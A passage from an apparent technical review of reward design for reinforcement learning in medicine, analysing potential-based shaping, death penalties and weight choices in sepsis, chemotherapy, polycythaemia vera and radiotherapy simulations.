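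The intermediate scores cancel, so the total depends only on where the patient started. No treatment can change that, so the extra rewards can't favour one policy over another. The terms still cancel under discounting because the formula includes γ. In terms of the Q-function from the opening section, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every dose in state s, so the dose with the highest value stays the same. Klassen notes that the same subtraction applies to the values of every policy, not just the best one, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

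The potential can be any function of the state, even a poor predictor of survival, without changing the best policy, but a good one makes learning easier. If the potential equaled the best achievable return from each state, the remaining long-run values would all be zero, and the program would have nothing left to learn about the distant future. Riachi and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the patient's risk of death as the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cites Wiewiora's result that, for Q-learning with a table, shaping has the same effect as starting the value estimates at Φ(s) instead of zero.

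The 20 points added when a patient dies return the points subtracted for the patient's initial state and later decline. A researcher might delete them because they look wrong, but then the second patient would total −12 and the first +2, and the difference would depend on the final organ failure score. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that a program can influence its final state, so the leftover term can change which policy is best. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode removes the problem. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately omits this correction to speed up learning more, and so loses the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. That may be reasonable in a simulated maze, but in medicine a changed policy can alter which patients are treated.

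### Why many clinical hints lack this guarantee

Riachi and colleagues observe that two well-known sets of intermediate rewards for sepsis don't have the required form. One is the formula by Raghu and colleagues, whose three terms depart from that form in different ways.

The first term subtracts 0.025 points when organ failure hasn't changed. Without discounting, the difference in potential between two identical states is zero, so this term is a penalty for time. The second term, −0.125 times the change in the organ failure score, is close to potential-based. It omits the discount factor γ, which at γ = 0.99 causes an error of about 0.01 points per step for a patient with a score of 10. It also omits the correction at the end of the episode. As a result, a patient who finishes with a score of 20 gets 1.9 points less than one who started equally ill and finishes with a score of 5, on top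 of any difference for survival or death. Since survival and death are 30 points apart, 1.9 points equals the reward for raising the probability of survival by about 6 percentage points.

The lactate term has the largest gap, because its cap on each change lets the program gain points when lactate jumps and then slowly falls back. Raghu and colleagues could have limited lactate's contribution by capping the lactate *level* and then taking differences between the capped levels. A rise and a fall back to the starting level would then cancel, however long each took.

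The other set comes from Peng and colleagues, who trained a model to predict each patient's risk of death and rewarded reductions in that risk, measured on a logarithmic scale. This too is almost a difference in potentials. Riachi and colleagues warn that the model predicts risk under past doctors' treatment, so its predictions may be wrong for patients treated under the new policy. With exact potential-based shaping, such errors would make the added reward less useful without changing the best policy. Because this reward isn't exactly of that form, they can affect which policy is best.

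None of this proves that either reward function produced a worse policy. Ng and colleagues showed that any other kind of added reward may do so unless one knows more about the problem. In a particular hospital, such a reward might leave every treatment decision unchanged, but this isn't guaranteed, so researchers would have to check.

Before correcting an intermediate reward, designers also need to decide whether it is a hint about the final outcome or part of the aim. If patients care about weeks of severe nausea even when they are eventually cured, nausea should affect which treatment is best. A potential-based penalty for nausea would cancel out over the course of treatment and have no effect on the choice. The same applies to the drug penalty in the simulation by Petersen and colleagues, which represents side effects. Potential-based shaping suits a blood test that matters only because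 it predicts survival. It can't help choose the weights for outcomes that matter in themselves, because it preserves the original reward function, including any mistakes in it.

### Infinite and very large penalties

Giving death a weight of minus infinity seems to put avoiding it above every other goal. Wirth and colleagues give chemotherapy as an example of a problem that seems to need such a weight. They add that infinite penalties break standard algorithms, so researchers have to pick arbitrary finite values.

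The algorithms break when death is scored as minus infinity because every treatment with any risk of death then has the same average return. The average is minus infinity whether the risk is 10%, 4% or one in a million. Kolobov and colleagues make this point for any problem in which every policy carries some risk of a dead end. In Q-learning, the first death moves the estimate for that dose a fraction of the way towards minus infinity, which makes it minus infinity, and no number of later survivors can raise it.

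Kolobov and colleagues propose a different criterion for such cases. In their example, climbers on Mount Everest want the plan with the best chance of reaching the summit without any deaths and, if several plans share that chance, the cheapest of them. The researchers also show that a high enough finite penalty leads to the same plan.

How large the penalty for a death, D, must be to put survival first depends on the available treatments. Suppose a cure scores 15 and the death rates of any two treatments are either equal or at least 1 percentage point apart. At D = 1,500, each extra percentage point of deaths lowers a treatment's average score by 15 points. No increase in the cure rate can make up for that, since even curing everyone adds only 15. The program therefore minimises deaths first and uses cure rates only to choose between treatments with equal death rates. If death rates can differ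 by as little as 0.01 percentage points, guaranteeing the same result requires a penalty of 150,000.

Few patients would want this. A treatment that cures 95 people in 100 and kills the other 5 would score below one that cures nobody and kills 4. A very large penalty is therefore not a cautious default that researchers can use when they are unsure of the right number. It is a strong claim about what patients want, in this case at least 100 cures for each extra death. (It also doesn't necessarily lead to gentle treatment, because untreated cancer kills too.)

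Putting deaths first still leaves open whether to count the side effects of patients who die. The criterion of Kolobov and colleagues compares costs only among courses that reach the goal. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant that also counts the costs of failed courses until the goal becomes unreachable. If the goal is survival, the original criterion excludes months of toxicity in a patient who eventually dies, while the variant includes the toxicity that occurred while survival was still possible.

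### Treatments that no set of weights will choose

Changing the weights may not reveal every reasonable compromise between cure and death. Any policy that is best for some set of positive weights is Pareto-optimal, but, as Riachi and colleagues mention, some Pareto-optimal policies aren't the best for any weighted sum.

An intermediate treatment with a 28% chance of cure and a 7% risk of death would cure more patients than the mild treatment in the earlier example and kill fewer than the aggressive one, so neither would beat it on both outcomes. Per 100 patients, going from mild to intermediate brings 8 extra cures and 3 extra deaths, or about 2.7 cures per death. Going from intermediate to aggressive brings 12 extra cures and another 3 deaths, or 4 cures per death. Any exchange rate low enough for the first step to raise the expected reward is also low enough for the second, so the intermediate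 treatment never scores highest. At C = 15 and D = 50, for example, the mild and aggressive treatments both score 1.0 and the intermediate one scores 0.7. A researcher who tries every value of D will see the policy switch directly from aggressive to mild and may conclude that no intermediate treatment exists.

The gap exists only among *deterministic* policies, which always give the same treatment to patients in the same state. Choosing between mild and aggressive treatment by coin toss would cure 30% of patients and kill 7%. This is better than the intermediate treatment, so excluding that treatment under the weighted sum is justified in theory.

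Outside a trial, a doctor would struggle to justify a coin toss between two such different treatments. A patient may also want the best chance of cure from a treatment whose own risk of death is below 8%. The intermediate treatment is the right choice for that patient, because the coin toss meets the limit only on average and half the time leads to a treatment with a 10% risk. No value of D can represent this preference, because D sets how many cures make up for a death and cannot set a limit on risk. Researchers who want to respect such limits have to keep cures and deaths separate.

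### Where exact results stop

All these results compare the best possible policies. They assume the program is given the true probabilities, or has enough data and training to learn them. Studies based on hospital records fall well short of that.

Even multiplying every reward by 100 can make a difference in practice. If the estimates are stored in a table that starts at zero, they are all 100 times larger throughout training, and the ranking of doses stays the same. But a neural network starts from random values that don't grow with the rewards. It also uses the same weights for many patient states, so a large correction after one death can disturb the estimates for other patients. Some algorithms also restrict estimates to a fixed range. The one Nanayakkara used spreads them over 51 steps between −1.5 and 1.5, for a reward of ±1. Changing the reward to ±100 without changing these limits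 would put nearly every outcome outside the range.

Nanayakkara's results show that learned values can be far from what the theory predicts. The data covered 18,472 sepsis patients, of whom 1,828 died, and only 0.07% of the hourly states were deaths. With a reward of ±1 and mild discounting, the value of a state should roughly track the patient's chance of survival. But in patients' last 24 hours before death, the median value was above 0.75 on a scale from the lowest value (0) to the highest (1), so 0.75 isn't itself a probability. The method that multiplies by estimated survival chances separated dying patients from survivors much better.

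The two methods learned different policies, although both aim at survival and should in theory lead to similar treatment. The ±1 reward led to more use of vasopressors as patients approached death, while the survival method, like the clinicians, used them less. This comparison doesn't show which policy is better, and Nanayakkara doesn't claim that it does. The survival method relied on a risk model trained with deaths heavily over-represented, which may explain part of the difference. As Nanayakkara notes, a program can also overestimate every value and still rank the treatments correctly. But the results do show that two methods with nearly the same goal can produce different treatment policies when a neural network has to learn from limited data.

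Noise matters most near a break-even point. In the cancer example with C = 15 and D = 60, the mild treatment is better by 0.6 points. If a researcher observes 100 patients on each treatment, the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points, roughly four times the difference. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 points would take about 7,100 patients per treatment. Raising the penalty for death makes the comparison depend more on deaths, which are rarer than cures in this example. The difference in deaths is also harder to detect. With 100 patients per treatment, it is 1.7 standard errors, compared with 3.2 for the difference in cures. Riachi and colleagues add that rewards given only at the end of a stay are harder to misspecify but make off-policy evaluation noisier.

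Shaping also loses some of its precision. The theorem concerns the best policy, and Bahrpeyma stresses that it does not describe how a neural network behaves during training. If researchers use a risk model as the potential and retrain it during learning, they must either score both ends of each stored transition with the same version of the model or follow a stricter rule that pairs successive versions. If they combine an old score for the earlier state with a new one for the later state, the potentials no longer cancel.

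Researchers can use the exact results to test their own training. Rewards of ±15 and ±100 have the same best policy if the formula contains nothing else and the discount factor is the same, so any difference between the learned policies must come from the learning procedure or from chance. Nanayakkara found that recommendations changed even between successive rounds of training under a single reward function, and averaged three rounds to steady them. Unless researchers know how much policies vary when the rewards stay the same, they can't tell whether new weights changed the treatment or whether another training run would have changed it anyway.

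## The simulated chemotherapy trial that scored death at −60

The simulated chemotherapy trial of Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng is simple enough for a reader to work out by hand how the −60 penalty for death combines with the other scores in the formula, and whether a different number would have changed the treatment.

### How a dose changes the patient

Each month the simulator updates two numbers, toxicity (W) and tumour size (M). With D for the dose, Zhao and colleagues use these equations:

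change in toxicity = 0.1 × max(M, M₀) + 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

change in tumour size = 0.15 × max(W, W₀) − 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

W₀ and M₀ are the patient's starting values, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 2. A dose above 0.5 adds toxicity and shrinks the tumour, and a dose below 0.5 does the reverse. Through the other two terms, a large tumour makes the patient sicker and a sick patient's tumour grows faster. Once the tumour is gone, only the first equation still applies.

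The risk of dying in a given month depends on toxicity and tumour size at the end of that month:

hazard = exp(−4 + W + M)

risk of death = 1 − exp(−hazard)

Toxicity and tumour size count equally here, which is the researchers' assumption and not a finding about any cancer. Zhao and colleagues say they fixed the constant in advance but don't give its value. The −4 comes from *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), in which Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues reran the simulation and attributed the number to the original study.

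A dose D adds 1.2 × (D − 0.5) to toxicity and subtracts the same amount from tumour size, and the risk of death depends only on the sum of toxicity and tumour size. So as long as some tumour remains at the end of the month, the dose doesn't affect the patient's risk of dying in that month. It matters for later months because it determines whether the patient enters them with a large tumour or with high toxicity. After a cure there is no tumour left to shrink, so any extra drug raises the risk of death.

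### The whole reward function

A patient who dies during the month scores −60 and nothing else. A survivor gets one score for toxicity and one for the tumour:

| What happened during the month | Score |
|---|---|
| Patient died | −60 |
| Toxicity fell by 0.5 or more | +5 |
| Toxicity rose by 0.5 or more | −5 |
| Toxicity changed by less than 0.5 | 0 |
| Tumour size is zero | +15 |
| Tumour shrank by 0.5 or more but is still there | +5 |
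| Tumour grew by 0.5 or more | −5 |
| Tumour changed by less than 0.5 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues explain the −60 penalty for death by noting that overall survival is the main outcome in most phase III trials, the large trials that test a treatment before approval. They chose +15 as a relatively high bonus for a cure. These reasons support a large penalty and a fairly large bonus, but they would support −40 and +20 equally well.

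Under these thresholds, the program can achieve a positive total score only by curing the patient, because a month that ends with a tumour present never scores above zero. Only the drug term shrinks the tumour, so shrinking it by 0.5 requires a drug term of at least 0.5, which also raises toxicity by at least 0.5. Whenever the program earns 5 points for shrinking a tumour without curing it, it therefore loses 5 for toxicity. Likewise, if a low dose earns 5 points by letting toxicity fall while a tumour is present, the program loses 5 because the tumour grows.

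The formula also adds the 15 points whenever the tumour size at the end of a month is zero, which taken literally means that a cured patient receives them every month until the trial ends. Zhao and colleagues describe the 15 points as a bonus for when a patient is cured, so their program may have added them only once. Four cures would then be needed to offset one death, whereas with monthly points a single cure in the third month would add 60 points by the end of the trial, enough to offset a death.

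### Scoring one patient

The patient from the opening section began with a toxicity of 0.30 and a tumour size of 1.05. Putting the learned doses into the equations gives the following course. The risks of death assume that the constant is −4.

| Month | Dose | Toxicity | Tumour | Toxicity score | Tumour score | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.50 | −5 | +5 | 7.9% |
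| 2 | 0.74 | 1.40 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 10.1% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.10 | 0 | −5 | +15 | 13.9% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.66 | 0 | 0 | +15 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.17 | 0 | 0 | +15 | 5.7% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | +15 | 3.6% |

A patient who survives scores a total of 55 points if the bonus is given monthly and 10 points if it is given once. Even in this example of successful treatment, the chance of dying during the six months is about 41%.

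In the last three months toxicity falls by between 0.45 and 0.48 a month, but this recovery earns no points. Even with no drug, toxicity would fall by 0.495 a month and miss the threshold. A patient whose tumour started at 1.00 instead of 1.05 could have reached the threshold and earned 5 extra points a month.

A death also lowers the total score by more than the 60 points in the formula, because the patient receives no further bonuses. If this patient died in month 4, the score for that month would be −60, and the three remaining bonuses, worth 45 points in total, would be lost. Under the monthly reading, the gap between living and dying at that point is therefore 105 points.

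### When would a different penalty change the dose?

Suppose tumour size and toxicity are both 1. The hazard is exp(−2), or 0.135, and the risk of death is 12.7%. If toxicity is 1.5 and tumour size is still 1, the hazard is exp(−1.5), or 0.223, and the risk is 20.0%. With death scored at −60, the extra 7.3 percentage points of risk lower the expected reward by 0.073 × 60, or 4.4 points.

Only patients who survive earn the 5 points for shrinking a tumour by 0.5. With a 20.0% risk of death, the shrinkage is worth 4.0 points on average, which is less than the 4.4 points expected to be lost to the added risk of death when the penalty is 60. The added risk stops being worthwhile at a penalty of about 54, so −60 already favours the cautious choice. If patients who died also earned the 5 points, the tipping point would be about 68, and −60 would favour shrinking the tumour.

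This comparison considers only the penalty for death. In the simulator, the jump in toxicity would also subtract 5 points, and a smaller tumour would bring the risk of death back down. A comparison of choices the program could really face has to extend at least two months ahead.

For example, a patient might start the trial with toxicity and tumour size both at 1 and, with two months left, have a toxicity of 1 and a tumour size of 0.75. This patient could receive either a full dose in both remaining months or a dose of 0.5 in both.

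| | Full dose twice | Half dose twice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death, month 5 | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Risk of death, month 6 | 18.3% | 16.2% |
| Score in month 5 if alive | −5 | 0 |
| Score in month 6 if alive | +10 | 0 |
| Toxicity at the end | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Tumour at the end | 0 | 1.07 |

The full dose cures the patient in month 6 and raises the risk of death in that month by 2.1 percentage points. For a patient who survives month 5, the full dose has an expected reward 1.9 points higher when the penalty for death is 60, and its expected reward stays higher until the penalty reaches about 150. Replacing −60 with −40 or −100 would therefore not change which dose is preferred for this patient.

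So the number can be far from decisive in one comparison and close to it in another. To find out how many simulated patients are near a tipping point, someone would have to train the program again at −40, −80 and so on. (The trial's length also does some of the work. Nothing after month 6 counts, so the formula ignores both the lingering toxicity of the cured patient and the growing tumour of the other.)

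### Learned doses against constant doses

The random doses in the training data were at least 0.5 in the first month, so every patient started on some treatment. Zhao and colleagues estimated the Q-function from these data with two regression methods. *Support vector regression* fits a smooth function and ignores errors below a set size. *Extremely randomized trees* average the predictions of many decision trees (50 in this study) whose splits are partly random.

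To test the learned policies they simulated a second trial, which compared them with ten constant doses from 0.1 to 1.0, using 200 new patients for each treatment. These are the averages after six months for the learned policies and four of the constant doses:

| Treatment | Toxicity | Tumour size | Sum | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, support vector regression | 1.276 | 1.993 | 3.269 | 44.2% |
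| Learned, randomized trees | 1.328 | 1.866 | 3.194 | 44.1% |
| Constant 0.1 | −0.411 | 4.737 | 4.326 | 24.0% |
| Constant 0.4 | 1.217 | 2.654 | 3.870 | 37.7% |
| Constant 0.7 | 3.016 | 1.203 | 4.219 | 27.5% |
| Constant 1.0 | 5.141 | 0.257 | 5.397 | 0.3% |

Among the ten constant doses, 0.4 gave the best survival. The learned policies improved on that by about 6.5 percentage points, although some constant doses led to smaller tumours and others to lower toxicity. The learned policies also did worse on the sum of tumour size and toxicity for the first three months, and better after that.

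Survival is a fair test because it doesn't depend on the scores, but the margin is less certain than it looks in the table. The difference is only about 1.3 standard errors if the survival figures are counts of survivors among 200 patients, though the figures are more precise if they are averages of calculated probabilities. Two quite different regression methods also gave nearly the same result, which lends the difference some support.

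With the constant −4, a rough calculation over the range of starting patients gives about 19% survival at a fixed dose of 0.4, half of what Zhao and colleagues report. They may have used a different constant or computed survival differently, so the monthly risks above illustrate the model but don't reproduce the original run.

The constant doses are a weak comparison for the learned policy, which can stop treatment. A patient on a constant full dose keeps getting it after the tumour has gone, when it can only do harm, and this is a large part of why hardly anyone survives it. The researchers didn't test a simple rule that also stops, such as a high dose until the tumour vanishes and none afterwards. Such a rule might have performed nearly as well as the learned policy without a reward function.

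This reward function led to a policy with better survival than any constant dose. The results can't be used to judge whether −60 was a good choice, because every learned policy in the study used it.

### An objection to the number, and what the original authors said

Fürnkranz and colleagues use the −60 as their main example of an arbitrary reward. They correctly count four thresholds and eight scores in the formula: two thresholds each for toxicity and tumour size, one score for death, three for toxicity and four for the tumour. They argue that in medicine such a numerical function "is extremely hard to specify and will always be subject to debate". Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues made the same objection a year earlier in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, a preliminary version of the work.

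Zhao and colleagues report no experiment testing how changing a score affects the doses. In their discussion, they say "it is unclear how changing these numbers affects the resulting optimal regimens" and call for further research. They do say that the choice of reward function plays a crucial role in reinforcement learning, but this is a remark about the whole field. Both papers therefore overstate what the group wrote when they say it had noticed that these scores strongly influenced the results.

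Calling −60 arbitrary is different from showing that the learned policy is sensitive to it. A reader of the later papers could think someone had already measured that sensitivity, but the original paper left the question open, and the objection that the number is arbitrary holds either way. If the policy hardly depends on the number, the arbitrariness is harmless, so the sensitivity is worth knowing.

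To improve the reward, Zhao and colleagues suggested basing it directly on the outcomes used in clinical trials, including survival adjusted for quality of life. Researchers could analyse data from past trials, model the factors that predict long-term survival, and build the reward from that model. They also thought that a clinically relevant reward function would need close collaboration with clinical researchers. A survival model could replace the 5 points for a shrinking tumour with a better-founded reward, but it wouldn't determine how much toxicity a patient should accept for a longer life.

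### Running the trial without scores

Fürnkranz and colleagues kept the simulator and dropped the points. Their program compares whole courses of treatment in pairs, using this rule:

- If the patient survives one course and dies in the other, the first is better.
- If the patient dies in both, neither is better.
- If the patient survives both, one course is better only if it is no worse on both peak toxicity over the six months and tumour size at the end, and better on at least one of them.

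The last part is Pareto dominance, under which a course with a smaller tumour but a higher peak toxicity than another counts as neither better nor worse. The program learns nothing from such a pair.

To turn these comparisons into a policy, the program takes a patient's state and two possible doses, and simulates ten pairs of treatment courses. In each pair, one course starts with each dose, and both continue under the current policy. The program records a preference for one dose if that dose wins significantly more often. From many such records, it fits a logistic regression for each pair of doses to predict which is better in a given state. The four permitted doses (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) require six of these models, and the policy chooses the dose that the most models predict to be better. The program then repeats the process with the improved policy, for at most ten rounds.

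The researchers trained a policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 new ones against the four constant doses and a policy that picked doses at random. None of the six policies beat another on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. However, the learned policy's average results lay beyond the range achievable by assigning patients to the four constant doses by lottery, while those of random dosing lay within it.

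They also ranked the six policies by each test patient's calculated probability of surviving the six months. The learned policy had the best average rank, and the researchers report that the difference was statistically significant. They give ranks, not death rates, so it isn't clear how many more patients would have lived. The preliminary version includes the comparison of toxicity and tumour size but not this ranking.

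### What the rerun leaves open

The rerun is good evidence that a program can learn a sensible policy in this simulator without anyone putting a number on death. It doesn't show that the −60 had led to worse treatment, because Fürnkranz and colleagues never varied the −60 or compared their policy with the one that Zhao's group had learned. Both policies beat constant dosing, but in separate experiments with different sets of permitted doses, so we can't tell from these results which is better.

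The choice of doses is a medical judgment. The researchers excluded a dose of zero because doctors commonly keep giving some drug to prevent a relapse. In this simulator a cured patient never relapses, so requiring a dose causes some needless toxicity in patients whom the original policy would have left almost untreated.

The preference rule also involves value judgements. It uses peak toxicity, so one terrible month counts the same as six. It uses the tumour's final size and ignores how it got there. It also treats all deaths alike, so dying in the sixth month after a fairly comfortable time ranks no better than dying in the first. Some patients would disagree with each of these choices, just as some would disagree with −60, but the rule has the advantage that patients could understand the choices it makes.

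The program puts survival first when it compares two individual courses, but it chooses a dose by counting wins, so survival is not guaranteed to come first in that choice. A comparison lost because the patient died counts the same as one lost because the patient survived with slightly higher toxicity and a slightly larger tumour. A dose could therefore in principle make up for a few deaths with many small wins. This is unlikely here because, under the equations used, lower toxicity and a smaller tumour usually go with fewer deaths. In a problem where they didn't, counting wins would create a trade-off between deaths and these smaller differences that nobody had chosen.

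Ten pairs are also too few to detect small differences in mortality reliably. If two doses led to death in 12.7% and 20.0% of courses, the safer dose would win on survival in about 1.7 of ten pairs and the other dose in about one. A significance test would nearly always fail to detect this difference, which lowered the average reward by 4.4 points under the original formula. A numerical reward would at least add up such small differences over many patients.

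The method also depends on the simulator, because it needs to run the same patient through different doses repeatedly, and hospital records contain each patient only once. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that needing a simulator is a strong assumption. Later research on learning from preferences relaxes it in various ways, which a later section covers.

### Replacing the score with survival time

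The 2009 trial was meant as a first step towards a real disease, advanced non-small cell lung cancer. *Reinforcement Learning Strategies for Clinical Trials in Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulated trial for that disease with two lines of treatment, a first course of drugs and a second for when the first is no longer enough. The program chooses the drugs for each line and decides whether to start the second line immediately after the first or wait.

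The reward in this design is overall survival, according to the slides of Kosorok (2013), *Kosorok Lecture*, so a patient who lives for eleven months contributes eleven months. There is no −60, no +15 and no threshold. For patients who drop out of a trial or are still alive when it ends, researchers know only that survival was longer than the time observed. The 2011 paper adapts support vector regression to handle these incomplete observations.

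A chart in Kosorok's slides shows average survival of between 8.9 and 11.3 months for the simulated trial's twelve fixed treatment sequences, and 17.5 months for a thirteenth bar, evidently the learned policy. As in 2009, the learned policy was compared with rules that treat every patient alike, in a simulator built so that different patients do best on different treatments.

The change makes sense for this disease because chemotherapy doesn't cure advanced lung cancer. Zhao gives this reason for making overall survival the main outcome in the 2009 dissertation that contains both designs. With no cures to score, the designer can't misjudge how much a cure should count relative to a death. Patients and doctors also understand a month of life, whereas a point has no clear meaning to them.

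But the reward function now gives toxicity a weight of zero. The simulator tracks the patient's quality of life alongside tumour size, but the program can use it to choose a treatment only insofar as it helps predict survival. A month in bed with severe side effects earns the same reward as a month of nearly normal life, and a treatment that adds a week of survival scores higher than its alternative, however the patient feels during that week.

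Leaving side effects out of the reward is a problem for the decision the trial was designed to improve. The dissertation describes three approved second-line drugs, docetaxel, pemetrexed and erlotinib, which appear to give similar survival but have very different side effects. A patient choosing between them would mostly be choosing between side effects. A program rewarded only for survival time would choose based on whatever small difference in survival it found, or on noise.

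## Other simulated patients: blood disease, radiotherapy and diabetes

Zhao and colleagues never varied the scores in their simulated chemotherapy trial, so it is unknown how much the learned doses depended on them. Other groups have changed a reward function and retrained in the same simulator, usually because they were disappointed with the first policy or wanted to compare two designs.

### Keeping three blood counts in range

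Polycythaemia vera is a chronic blood cancer in which the bone marrow makes too many red cells, white cells and platelets. De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025), in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, used Q-learning to choose doses of givinostat, an experimental drug that slows this production. Too little leaves the counts high, and too much pushes them below safe levels.

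| Blood count | Target | Severe toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Platelets (billion per litre) | 150 to 400 | Below 75 |
| White cells (billion per litre) | 4 to 10 | Below 3 |
| Haematocrit (red cells' share of blood volume) | Below 45% | No limit set |

The simulator calculates how much drug is in the body and how this changes the three counts. Each virtual patient has a personal set of parameters, drawn from distributions that researchers had fitted to clinical data. De Carlo and colleagues trained the program on 98 such patients, chosen to differ widely in their response to the drug. *A clinical trial simulator to predict the effect of an adaptive dosing*, by Tosca, Bartolucci and colleagues, had already presented a simulator for the same disease and counts.

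The program picks a starting dose between 50 and 200 mg a day. Every 28 days it can keep the dose or change it by 25 mg, based on the last dose and on whether each count is too high, on target or too low. Severe toxicity forces a 14-day break, whatever the reward function. Treatment lasts eight months. A patient with all three counts on target has a *complete response*.

### The penalty for severe toxicity

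The original reward for each cycle of treatment was:

reward = 0 if platelets are below 75 or white cells below 3

reward = R(platelets) + R(white cells) + R(haematocrit) otherwise

Each R has the same form:

R = 10 × level + 7 × days in range + 5 × trend

The three parts run from 0 to 1. *Level* is highest near the middle of the target range, *days in range* is the share of the cycle spent on target, and *trend* favours steady counts, or movement back towards the target. A perfect cycle therefore earns 66 points. De Carlo and colleagues gave *level* the largest weight because doctors adjust the dose by the count at the end of the cycle. This explains the order of the weights 10, 7 and 5, but not their sizes. (Haematocrit has no lower limit, so a patient at 25%, who would be markedly anaemic, still gets almost full marks.)

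With this reward the program learned to give doses that rarely caused severe toxicity but were often too low to normalise the counts. The researchers judged the penalty too strong and removed the first line of the formula. In the softened version, the reward is always the sum of the three R terms, and the level score simply keeps falling as platelets or white cells drop. For platelets below 150 it is

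level = 0.643 × exp(−0.01 × (150 − platelets)) − 0.143

"Softened" understates this change. A fall in platelets from 80 to 70 crosses the threshold for severe toxicity but now lowers the level score by only 0.03, or 0.3 of the 66 points.

Take two patients whose haematocrit is a steady 40%. The first has had too much drug and ends the cycle with 70 platelets and a steady, ideal white cell count. The second has had too little, and both platelets (450) and white cells (12) are still slightly high but falling. Putting these values into the formulas gives:

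| | Original reward | Softened reward |
|---|---|---|
| Too much drug, platelets at 70 | 0 | At least 45 |
| Too little drug, two counts slightly high | 32 to 37 | 32 to 37 |

The change reverses the order of the two outcomes. It also moves the point at which a higher dose becomes worthwhile. Suppose a higher dose scores 60 in patients who tolerate it, and a lower dose scores 50 in everyone. Under the original reward, the higher dose has the better average only if fewer than one patient in six develops severe toxicity. If a cycle with severe toxicity scores 45 instead of 0, the limit is two in three. (This ignores the points lost later, during the forced break.)

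### Response and toxicity after the change

De Carlo and colleagues report that complete responses rose significantly among the training patients after they changed the reward. Their main article gives no response or toxicity rate for the first policy. The closest published figure comes from a 2023 conference abstract by De Carlo, Tosca and Magni, *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and PK-PD modelling to enable precision dosing*, in which a learned policy achieved a complete response in 71% of 98 patients. The reward for that policy also penalised severe toxicity, but the abstract doesn't give the formula, so it may not be the first policy from the main article.

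According to the abstract, the learned policy earned about 4% more reward than the dosing protocol proposed for a clinical trial (43,185 points against 41,481), but the protocol produced more complete responses (79% against 71%). A reader who compared only the rewards would have chosen the policy that normalised fewer patients.

The 2025 article gives full results for the softened reward. The first two rows come from ten new sets of 98 patients, and the rest come from the training patients.

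| Policy | Complete response | Patients with severe toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| One learned policy for all, softened reward (new patients) | 77% | 40.3% |
| Clinical protocol (new patients) | 83% | 14.3% |
| One learned policy for all, softened reward | 75% | 43.9% |
| Clinical protocol | 79% | 12.2% |
| A separate learned policy for each patient, original reward | 93% | 0% |

De Carlo and colleagues describe the learned policy as similar to the protocol in efficacy and less safe. But it did worse on both responses and severe toxicity, so no weighting of the two would favour it. Most of the toxicity came early, because the policy started patients on 150 or 200 mg, while the protocol started them on 100 mg.

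Training, as well as the reward, may explain the riskier policy. The program could have chosen the protocol's starting dose and moved in the same 25 mg steps, so a policy close to the protocol was available. Either the riskier policy scored higher under the softened reward, or training failed to find the best policy. The article doesn't report the two policies' average rewards, which would help to tell these explanations apart. Training the single policy took 52 days on the researchers' computer, so repeating it many times with different weights would have been impractical.

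The policies in the last row of the table used the original reward, which had seemed too harsh, yet they avoided severe toxicity altogether and achieved the most responses. A single policy for everyone will either cause some toxicity in sensitive patients or undertreat resistant ones. If the program has information on how each patient will react, most of that conflict disappears, and the size of the penalty matters much less. The harsh penalty was therefore a problem only when information about the patient was limited.

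However, De Carlo and colleagues assumed that the model described each patient perfectly and that all the patient's parameters were known before the first dose, which is information no doctor has. They suggest estimating the parameters during treatment and retraining the program as blood test results come in.

They also tried a third reward for the individual policies, which added a bonus for a complete response in the eighth month, and response rose from 93% to 100%. They chose this target because it was a main outcome of the planned phase III trial. OncLive's *FDA Grants Fast Track Designation to Givinostat for Polycythemia Vera* describes a phase III trial with a different main outcome, response at week 48, which also requires a normal spleen size. The simulator doesn't model the spleen, so no reward weight could train the program to target that outcome.

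### Two rewards for one simulated tumour

In *Reinforcement Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Fractioning Automation*, Moreau, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021) planned from the start to compare rewards. Radiotherapy is usually split into many sessions, called fractions, so that healthy tissue can recover in between. Their simulator models a tumour growing among healthy cells on a 50-by-50 grid, and the program chooses a dose of between 1 and 5 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation) for each fraction.

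The first reward, "killed", counts cells after each fraction:

(cancer cells killed − 5 × healthy cells killed) / 100,000

The second reward, "killed and dose", also subtracts dose/200. Both rewards subtract 1 point if treatment fails. If it succeeds, both add 0.5 points and subtract 1/3,000 of a point for every healthy cell lost since the start, and the second subtracts dose/200 again. Under the second reward, 1 Gy lowers the score by as much as killing 100 healthy cells during treatment. Moreau and colleagues chose the constants by experiment, to keep training stable.

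They trained two kinds of program with each reward. A *deep Q-network*, which does Q-learning with a neural network, chose a dose once a day in steps of 0.5 Gy. The other, *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), could choose any dose in the range and wait between 12 and 72 hours before the next one. All four learned policies eliminated the tumour in every test, while the conventional schedule of 2 Gy a day did so in 99% of tests.

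| Program and reward | Total dose (Gy) | Fractions | Average dose per fraction (Gy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional schedule | 65.6 | 32.8 | 2.0 |
| Deep Q-network, killed | 35.6 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| Deep Q-network, killed and dose | 32.1 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| DDPG, killed | 38.5 | 35.1 | 1.1 |
| DDPG, killed and dose | 39.4 | 38.1 | 1.0 |

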